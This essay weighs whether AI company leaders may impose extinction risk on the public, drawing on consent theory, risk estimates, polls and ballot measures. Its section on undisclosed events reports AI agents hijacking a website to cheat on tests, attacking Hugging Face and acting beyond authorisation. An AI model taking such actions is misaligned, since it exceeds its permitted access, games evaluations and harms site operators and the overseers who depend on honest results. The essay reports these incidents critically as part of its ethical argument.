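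Amodei accepts part of this claim when he says that those enriched by AI have a responsibility for its economic effects. The pledges are a poor way to settle the debt, however, because a donor, unlike a debtor, can choose who gets the money and can change his mind. Anthropic's early gifts include money for a food bank and a winter shelter in the San Francisco Bay Area. These are good causes, but people in Lagos and Jakarta bear the same risk from an uncontrolled AI system as people there. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reported another possible way to share the gains. The stake would benefit only Americans and give their government a financial reason to let OpenAI grow.

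Nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction. If AI leaders owe people anything for exposing them to that risk, they have to provide it beforehand, through safety research, independent inspection and slower releases. Nuclear power offers a precedent for smaller disasters. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American reactor operators carry private insurance, and Congress later made them also promise payments into a shared fund. The act also capped their liability, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accident.

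### How people judge acts done for profit

People tend to judge profit-makers harshly. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who approves a programme to raise profits after learning that it will also harm the environment, and who says he does not care about that. The others read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he had helped it intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave him an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful case and 1.4 for praise in the helpful one.

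In the four experiments of *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain found that people can judge a good deed done for personal gain more harshly than a plainly selfish act. In one experiment, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Participants thought worse of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although at the shelter he also helped homeless people. Newman and Cain think a self-interested good deed makes people imagine a purer one, while a selfish act does not. The effect shrank when they reminded participants that the person or company could have chosen to do no good at all. Anthropic's founders may therefore face more scorn for their pledges than other billionaires do for promising nothing, which would be unfair.

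Amit Bhattacharjee, Jason Dana and Jonathan Baron ran seven studies for *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (2017). Americans in their samples thought that more profitable firms and industries did more harm to society. They also expected an imaginary organisation to do more harm when it was described as "for-profit" rather than "non-profit", with everything else the same. Asking them to think about how a firm earns profits over many years softened this view.

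These experiments measure attitudes, which can be common but mistaken. They give AI leaders some grounds for saying that the public underrates them. But a firm's profits are a sign of social value only when most of the harm from its products falls on its customers, because customers can refuse to buy. An uncontrolled AI system would also endanger people who never bought anything, so a participant who distrusted an AI company's profits might be right for a reason the studies did not examine.

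### A weapon and a general-purpose product

Unlike the bomb, AI has peaceful uses that count in its makers' favour, and customers already pay a great deal for them. Anthropic charges mostly by how much coding, research and analysis its models do. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000.

The medical case is stronger. Galloway describes an AI model at the Cleveland Clinic that detects sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills about 350,000 Americans a year. It helped cut the hospital's sepsis deaths by 41%, and he calculates that using it everywhere could save more than 140,000 lives annually. His estimate holds only if every hospital does as well as one of the best in the country, but even a quarter of the benefit would be remarkable. He also mentions new antibiotics and a system that can detect pancreatic cancer up to three years earlier.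 Amodei's father died of a disease that later became curable, so he knows from experience the harm a delay in research can do.

These benefits count in favour of a particular project only if they depend on it. A hospital can detect sepsis with a model made for that job and does not need one that might escape its makers' control. The leaders have to show what the next, more dangerous system would add and how much people would lose by getting it later.

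We can put a rough upper limit on that loss. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would lose 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, as many as would be lost in 133 years of delay. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction.

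If the risk is as high as Musk's 20%, and an extra year or two would reduce it as much as Amodei expects, the benefits are a good reason to build advanced AI eventually, but not to hurry. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000 can reasonably conclude that the benefits do justify hurrying, because a delay could then remove very little risk. This calculation also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which would be false if a more careless company took the lead. And it adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A patient with a year to live might gladly take a risk that a healthy child's parents would refuse, and large benefits do not mean that either has consented.

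### The reply that research needs revenue

AI leaders defend profit on practical grounds, arguing that frontier research is too expensive for a charity and that a laboratory that cannot pay for computers cannot study the safety of the most capable systems. OpenAI's history and the scale of Anthropic's obligations support this argument, although published figures for those obligations differ according to what they include. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) gives nearly $900 billion for all of Anthropic's computing commitments.

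The need for money explains why a company sells its products, but not why anyone should build the next system at the current speed. Governments could also have paid for the research, as they did in 1942. Commitments to pay for computers also change a company. Anthropic needed revenue to fund its research, and it now depends on that research to earn enough to meet those commitments. According to Mowshowitz, its business plan relies on AI that helps to improve itself, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. In his September essay, Amodei had given the same development as a reason for the industry to slow down.

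A pause in training would not stop the income at once, because customers pay for models that already exist, but income could fall quickly if a rival had a better model. Mowshowitz blames weaker models for part of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the summer of 2026, though revenue still rose 45% in three months. But he also counted $131 billion in hand before the share sale, which brought in about $79 billion more. The company's operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million.

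## Public warnings from the people building AI, 2023–2026

Several AI leaders have said on television that their own technology might kill everyone. The wartime atomic scientists had less freedom to voice their concerns. Joseph Rotblat had to hide from his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, and Leo Szilard's petition never reached the president.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who ran the three leading laboratories. Two co-founders of xAI also signed, but Musk's name is not on the list. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the same day, noted that nobody had signed for Meta.

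The sentence committed its signers to very little, since it contained no probability, no date and no plan for who should do what. A person could sign it believing the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in two. But by signing, the three chief executives endorsed the claim that AI might end humanity, and they continued to build it.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces much of what he posted on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the most capable people. He wrote that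 the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Coxon was complaining about where the AI race would lead. He gave no probability, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

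Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

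Journalists soon combined the two warnings. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported a forecast of more than 10% by 2030. This paired Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, although Coxon had given no number and Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. By 11 September Altman was answering questions about a 10% chance of extinction before the end of the decade, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger had claimed.

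Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. The institute tests frontier models for the British government. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% and called for a pause in AI development. He added that he was "not claiming precision". He explained, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavred, that he had long thought the risk was between 10% and 90%, and eventually decided that the honest course was to give the middle of the range. His 50% therefore mostly reflects his uncertainty, and he doubts that anyone will know the answer before it is too late to change course.

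### What the executives now say

Executives' estimates differ from researchers' because executives have more power over the outcome and usually more money at stake. The executives' figures used to be as blunt as Hubinger's. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts Musk's estimate at 10% to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%, but the executives' latest statements are vaguer.

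Musk discussed the subject with *The Economist* in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) says he repeated his range of 10% to 20%, but in the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's account, the interviewer supplied the figures and Musk did not dispute them. She asked whether he would board a rocket with the same chance of exploding and killing him, and he said he would. He may have the right to accept that risk for himself, but AI would also put eight billion other people at risk. By 1 December he was saying only that the probability of AI destroying humanity was not zero, according to Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

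Amodei told CNN in September that there was "some chance that things will go wrong" but that it was "not all that high". He said he had once quoted single probabilities because they were easy to express, but had come to think they made the future sound like a roll of the dice. In the interview, which Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* quotes at length, he said instead that the chance of disaster would be very low if the industry took the right paths and could be higher than 10% if it took the wrong ones.

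This is a sensible way to talk for someone who helps choose the path. A driver should not forecast the chance that he will drive home drunk, because he can decide not to. But talking this way calls for at least two estimates, and Amodei did not estimate what happens if Anthropic carries on as planned or what happens if it slows down.

Altman has consistently refused to put a number on the risk of AI causing human extinction. In July he called the odds "very low" but would not give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he told Shontell that he did not know how anyone could estimate the odds, but that a 10% risk would be unacceptable. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) quotes him as adding that companies must avoid taking such a risk whether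 "it's 10 or eight or six". He also said that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk and never would, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

These remarks are hard to reconcile. If nobody can estimate the risk, Altman cannot know that it is very low, or that OpenAI has kept it under 10%. Perhaps he meant only the models OpenAI has built so far, and Coxon agrees with him about those, but that would not be evidence about the next one.

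According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, Hassabis called Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development the right path. Hassabis does not seem to have published his own figure for the risk.

Coxon claims that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account, though it is consistent with the softening of their public language. Executives might also have softened their language because they realised that their old figures were guesses.

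### Three in a million and one in ten

Arthur Compton reportedly set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which meant about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945. Hubinger's 10%, applied to today's population of about 8.2 billion, gives 820 million expected deaths, nearly 120,000 times as many.

| Chance of extinction | Source | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | Compton's reported limit, with the population of 1945 | 7,000 |
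| 0.38% | Superforecasters and other experts, by the end of the century | 31 million |
| 10% | Hubinger's minimum, within a decade | 820 million |
| 20% | The top of Musk's range, if everyone dies | 1.6 billion |
| 50% | Irving, with no fixed date | 4.1 billion |

The second row comes from a study described by The Irish Times, which involved 89 "superforecasters", people with better than average records of prediction.

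The figure of 820 million expected deaths is an average. With a 10% chance of extinction, probably nobody dies, but everybody might, and no likely outcome kills 820 million people. Many would think this risk worse than the certain loss of a tenth of humanity, because extinction would leave nobody to recover.

Compton's figure is a disputed recollection of the most risk he would have accepted, while Hubinger's is a guess at how much risk there is. An estimate of risk can be compared with a limit, but nobody is sure what Compton's limit was, and nobody can measure the risk from AI.

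Whether a bomb could ignite the air depended on the properties of nitrogen, not on what anyone did, so physicists could work towards an answer with calculations and, later, measurements. Whether AI will kill everyone depends on machines that do not exist yet and on what companies and governments do about them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, writes that there is no scientific way to set the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI, puts the odds at 10% to 20% and says that anyone offering such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

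Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the 10% figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that the figure is falsely precise. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, goes further and writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world.

But cluelessness about the risk does not help an AI leader justify continuing. To keep expected deaths below 7,000 at today's population, he would need to put the chance of extinction under about one in 1.2 million. Someone who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 50% cannot say that. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, which Véliz thinks closest to the truth, is more than 4,000 times too high. AI leaders therefore cannot cite the physicists as a precedent for accepting risks of the size they describe,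 though this does not prove that they are exceeding the right limit, since Compton never explained why he chose his.

### What a warning changes

A public warning lets people respond. By the weekend after Coxon's resignation, proposed legislation ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The public could not have demanded such measures in 1944, because the physicists could not have warned them without revealing the bomb. The difference therefore reflects the physicists' circumstances more than their characters, but the public is still better off with a warning.

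How much a warning helps people depends on what they can do about it. If the Army had told the ranchers near the Trinity test that their milk was contaminated, they could have thrown it away. A family told that superintelligence might kill them can only press their government to act, so this type of warning helps little unless governments are able and willing to respond.

People who gave these warnings also cannot plead ignorance of the danger. A factory worker at Oak Ridge could honestly say that he had not known what he was making, but after signing the 2023 statement, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis could not say that they had never thought about extinction. Criminal law in many countries usually treats a reckless person, who noticed a danger and went ahead without good reason, more severely than a careless one, who should have noticed it but did not.

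It would be unreasonable, though, to blame Amodei more than a rival who knows just as much and keeps quiet. Knowing about the danger makes it worse to keep building AI, but admitting that knowledge counts in an executive's favour. An executive who avoids studying the risk so that he can plead ignorance later is no less to blame.

A warning can release a person from the duty to stop if it lets others avoid the danger. A sign saying that a dog bites is enough when people can stay out of the garden, but not when the owner lets the dog loose in the street. A warning about an uncontrolled AI system would not be enough either, because nobody could avoid the system by declining to use it.

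What else the person could do also matters. Coxon had no power to slow Anthropic down, so he did most of what he could by withdrawing his own work and telling people why. Hubinger stayed, but his job is to reduce the danger he describes, which gives him a better reason for staying than a pretraining researcher would have. A chief executive can change what the whole company does, so he has to do more than warn. As Umoh puts it, "a warning has to lead to a decision" about what the company will do differently.

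By that test the record is mixed. Amodei told CBS that the speed of progress was "a warning sign that we need to slow down". When the interviewer asked whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said no, but that it must test each generation properly. The Business Times reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would call for caution, then moved them as competition increased. But Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models until it could make a case that continuing was safe, according to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). This conditional pause is the sort of decision Umoh asks for, provided that someone outside the company can judge whether it has met the condition.

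### What the companies did not announce

Companies have been less open about some events that have already happened. In early September 2026, the public learned from Reuters that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a communally edited German website earlier that year. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), the agents used the site as a base for cheating in tests and for other unauthorised behaviour. On 17 September, according to OKdiario, OpenAI published six more cases of agents out of control.

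The wartime justification for secrecy does not apply here. OpenAI could have described what happened without publishing a method for others to copy, and it had no enemy who would have gained from the news. If the company knew about the hijacking for months, it withheld information that could have led anyone running a similar site to look for intruders and legislators to ask what else had escaped.

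OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, so it does not hide every failure. But its leaders had been talking publicly about extinction for years, and warning of a distant catastrophe harms a company less than admitting that its product recently broke into someone's website. Such an admission is also better evidence, because outsiders can check it.

Anthropic has limited outside scrutiny in another way. CBS reports that the company had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic disclosed this itself, so it did not deceive anyone. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, and whatever Anthropic's reason, British testers could have examined its model in confidence. An uncontrolled system would endanger people in Britain as much as people in the United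 States.

### Exaggeration, marketing and belief

The suspicion that the warnings are advertising dates from the day the 2023 statement was published, when the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Salon calls the idea that these companies could end humanity "self-flattery" and argues that it attracts investors by suggesting a breakthrough is near. Its best example is Altman, who warned electricity companies about an AI attack on the grid while trying to sell them OpenAI's products.

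A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so it is useful to check whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. They could be wrong, but a wish to raise Anthropic's share price does not explain what they said.

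While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, Amodei replaced his old risk estimate of 10% to 25% with "not all that high". If talk of extinction helped sell shares, one would expect executives to have played up the risk before a sale. The marketing theory explains some of the pitches to customers fairly well, but it explains the September warnings poorly.

Other sceptics think the warnings are sincere but inflated. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, told Scribner's readers through a post on X that extinction by AI was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. This can happen, because attention is limited. But existing harms from AI companies would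 add to the case against their leaders without showing that the larger danger is unreal.

How to judge a leader depends partly on which of these accounts is true of him. If he does not believe his own warnings, he is deceiving people and frightening them for money. In that case he is not knowingly risking their lives, but he may be careless, since some of his own researchers take the danger seriously.

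If an AI company leader believes the warnings, he is still to blame for going ahead even if they are false, just as a man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun into a crowd has done something terrible even if the chamber was empty. The physicists were also mistaken about a danger, but their mistake helps excuse them, because a German bomb would have been a reason to build an Allied one. Believing that AI may kill everyone gives the leader a reason to stop, and he has acted against it.

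A leader who believes the warnings with good reason and keeps building AI must show that stopping would make catastrophe more likely. Coxon says many people at Anthropic think it would, because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. If they are right, they can consistently warn about the technology and build it. Otherwise they are taking a risk that, as far as anyone knows, the atomic scientists never took, since Hans Bethe and his colleagues went ahead because they had calculated that the air would not burn.

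## Whether the people exposed to AI risk have consented

People can be told about a danger without being asked whether they accept it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, complained that nobody developing advanced AI "has been asking humanity if this is OK" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). No company has asked everyone, and none could. But some of the people at risk have agreed to something, though how much varies widely.

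### Who is at risk and what they have agreed to

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts by asking who faces the danger, who benefits and who makes the decision. One person may do all three, as a mountaineer does. The founder of an AI company also does all three, and would die in a human extinction along with everyone else. People who face the danger without benefiting or deciding have the strongest claim that they should have been asked for their consent.

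Users of AI products have usually clicked to accept a company's terms, which cover matters such as payment, privacy and permitted uses. In doing so they agreed to use the current service, but they did not consent to the company training a more dangerous successor. Even a clause that mentioned extinction would bind only the person who accepted it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, criticises utilitarian theory for not distinguishing between taking a serious risk for some advantage and exposing another person to it.

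Many people have not accepted any terms for using AI. In a November 2025 survey of 1,090 American adults, the research organisation NORC found that 38% never used AI for personal activities, down from 51% in April (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Some of that 38% may have used it at work.

Employees of AI companies come closest to informed consent. They know more about the danger than almost anyone, their employers pay them well, and they can resign, as Coxon did. But taking a job does not mean agreeing to everything the company might later build. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Even employees who accept the risk cannot accept it on behalf of their neighbours.

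American citizens have never voted on whether companies should build superintelligence, but they can elect people who would forbid it. This gives them some power over the decision, though being able to object doesn't mean they have agreed.

About 96% of people live outside the United States and cannot vote for the lawmakers who could regulate American AI companies. Kenya's government, for example, can keep an AI product off the Kenyan market, but it could not keep out a system that had escaped its makers' control.

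About three in ten people alive today are under 18. Parents may accept a risk for a child, as when they agree to an operation, but they should do so for the child's good and not for somebody else's profit. People not yet born cannot consent. If AI ended humanity, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. If people instead permanently lost control of their affairs, later generations would be born into that condition without having had a choice.

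### When one person may endanger another

If people needed permission for every risk they impose on others, they could do very little in daily life. Philosophers have therefore proposed several accounts of when imposing a risk is acceptable.

The simplest rule requires the actual consent of everyone at risk. It is appealing because people have no right to gamble with someone else's life, however much they might gain. But it would also let any resident of a town stop anyone else from driving there. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that people would block one another and create "a society of stalemates".

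Defenders can relax the rule by exempting small risks, or by letting people impose risks if they compensate anyone they harm. Robert Nozick saw in 1974 that exempting small risks is difficult to justify. If stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, it is hard to say why imposing a small chance of a much worse harm does not violate the rights of the person put at risk. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that both approaches run into serious practical problems.

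Compensation and an exemption for small risks both do little to justify the actions of an AI leader who accepts a high catastrophe estimate. Compensation is impossible if nobody is left to pay or receive it. An exemption for small risks might cover driving, since road crashes kill about one American in 9,000 each year. But Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly 90 times as high. The driving example shows that strict consent is too demanding as a general rule, but it doesn't show that people may impose a much larger risk without asking.

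In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest example, but an accident too large for an AI company to insure might also exceed this limit. One worry is that nobody can repair a single death either, so anyone defending the principle has to explain why it does not also forbid driving.

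A democracy can approve a risk without everyone agreeing to it. People differ about how much danger a benefit is worth, and giving each of them one vote is a fair way to decide. The losers have a reason to accept the result, because they may win next time. The main difficulty is that a majority can impose a danger on people who voted against it or had no vote. For example, a country could vote to put a toxic waste dump beside its border, upwind of its neighbour.

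Extinction would kill people who had no vote on whether to take the risk, and there would be no later election in which the losing side could reverse the decision. A bare majority therefore seems too weak to approve it. Amending the US Constitution usually requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and an amendment can be undone later. A treaty could represent more of the world's people, although some of them did not choose the governments that would sign for them.

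Hansson (2003) argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Under such a system, you may endanger me by driving, and in return I may endanger you. This explains why driving is acceptable when nobody has asked the pedestrians, and why a factory may not poison a village that gets nothing from it. But somebody has to decide what counts as fair, especially when people exchange different things, such as danger from a chemical plant for cheaper medicine. The person exposed may also disagree that the system is to her advantage.

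AI fits this account less well than driving does. Most adults can get a driving licence, but hardly anyone can train a frontier model, so most people would have to receive benefits in return for the risk. The benefits must reach each person, not just raise the average. More than two billion people have no internet access, yet an uncontrolled system would endanger them as much as it would endanger paying subscribers. A company could make the exchange fairer by sharing its gains widely before any catastrophe.

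Another approach is to look for a principle that each person could accept in advance. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends a view of this kind called ex ante contractualism. It compares people's claims one at a time and favours the action that satisfies the strongest claim. Each claim is measured by what that person can expect before the outcome is known. Suppose a vaccine protects every child from a common and deadly disease but kills one child in a million. Before the injections, the vaccine is the best choice for every child, including the one who will die. So parents can accept it without anyone treating that child's death as justified by the benefit to the others.

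The method gives an odd result when applied to AI. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone soon. A healthy woman of 20, who would otherwise live another 60 years, loses six years on average, assuming she gains nothing from it. A man with one year to live, whom AI would certainly cure if it did not kill him, might gain 30 more years, or about 27 on average. His claim is stronger than hers, and because the method never adds claims together, it would remain decisive even against the claims of billions of healthy young people. If he has only a 5% chance of being cured in time, his average gain falls to about 1.4 years and her claim is stronger.

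It is hard to believe that one patient's prospects should decide whether humanity takes such a risk. Korbinian Rüger argues more generally, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, that ex ante contractualism has implications its own supporters would find very hard to accept. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that the view gives too much weight to information about who people are. Under it, a tiny risk spread over a thousand workers may be acceptable, but the same death becomes unacceptable once somebody learns which worker will die. Suikkanen also finds problems with judging only by the results, and proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they lived with. Endörfer adds, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, that the ex ante view does not secure compensation for the people whom the risk ends up harming.

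Extinction also differs from many public risks, which are tolerable because they harm only a few of the many people exposed, so each person's risk is low. If a factory's fumes kill ten people a year in a country of ten million, each resident's annual risk is about one in a million. A 10% chance of extinction gives every person a 10% chance of dying, however many people there are. And in the vaccine case the other children live because of the programme that killed one of them, whereas extinction leaves no one to benefit.

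If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, every account except strict individual consent could probably allow people to build advanced AI. At 10%, none of them clearly does. The fourth might allow it if the benefits to each person were large and likely enough. But showing that people could accept a principle doesn't show that they have accepted it, and it could replace asking them only if nearly everyone would obviously say yes.

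### The Superintelligence Statement and the polls

The most prominent demand for public approval is the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it that day. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

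Under the statement, developers would have to meet both conditions, so public support could not make up for missing evidence of safety. Silence would count as refusal, whereas at present companies may proceed unless somebody stops them. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition well, but the second goes further, because people could reject even a safe superintelligence. The statement does not specify which public must agree, how large a majority is needed or how to measure support.

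Aguirre complained that nobody had asked humanity, then added, "We did". The poll the institute commissioned covered 2,000 American adults, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives its margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters described superhuman AI as far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents then chose how it should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never, and 34% said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The article discloses that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.

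More than half of the 64% who were against building it now would therefore accept it under some conditions. Tegmark was less careful when he claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He appears to have based this on the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But people who did not choose that option may be undecided, and Bryson Gillette classed 16% as willing to let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible.

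By one measure, people who knew more about AI were more worried. The pollsters tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among those who scored well, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. But people who described themselves as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than adults in general. So it is too simple to say that the public objects out of ignorance, or that everyone who understands AI opposes it.

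Other national polls mostly ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports responses to a question about the speed of AI's advance. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how people felt about AI in daily life. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC.

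| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | The speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly; 19% about right; 2% too slowly; 16% not sure |
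| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22 to 28 June 2026 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited; 9% more excited than concerned; 37% equally both |
| AP-NORC, reported by Fortune | US adults, published 8 October 2026 | The speed at which AI is developing | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

The answers about speed are consistent, and the worry crosses party lines. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. But someone may say this because she fears for her job, without thinking about extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share wanted it to protect workers. A more relevant result came shortly before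 the November elections, when Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### Why answers, use and silence are not consent

A person consents to a risk only if she roughly understands what she is agreeing to, can refuse, and gives her agreement to somebody who then relies on it. A poll does not meet most of these conditions. Respondents answer a stranger's question in a few seconds, nothing happens as a result, and 2,000 of them cannot agree for the other 340 million Americans. Even if 64% had favoured superhuman AI, the companies would not have had anyone's consent.

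Polls can still show that a claim about public opinion is false. An AI leader who says the public wants what he is building needs evidence, and these results are evidence against him. He might reply that people misjudge the danger. But Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts make mistakes too, and that for an outsider the possibility of such a mistake may be a large part of the risk. When experts and the public disagree widely, something has gone wrong between them, but the public isn't necessarily at fault.

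Heavy use of a product shows that people find it useful, but not that they approve of the industry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. Some use it because their employers expect them to or because their competitors use it, and using it for those reasons does not amount to endorsing its safety. Customers do have some influence, though, because the companies would have less money for the next system if customers stopped buying.

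A legislature's silence is even weaker evidence of consent. Congress may fail to act because its members disagree, companies lobby them, or they expect a veto. Its inaction shows only that the law does not forbid the work, not that Congress has authorized it. It is also hard to infer approval of AI from the votes that elected the legislators, since the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI.

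John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's objection applies even more strongly to the risk of extinction from AI, since nobody can move out of its reach. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

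### Ballot measures and bills

Voters in some places have had a binding say on part of the industry. On 3 November 2026, ten American states held local votes on data centres, the buildings of computers that companies use to train and run AI. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts 41 measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's finding that the results of 46 of the 47 measures decided so far that year favoured tighter limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of certain industrial projects.

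Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens had started more than half of the November measures and that 77% of voters opposed data centre development. A campaign group said that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is right, the companies had ample opportunity to make their case and still lost. Trying to persuade voters is a normal part of an election, and it respects them more than never asking them.

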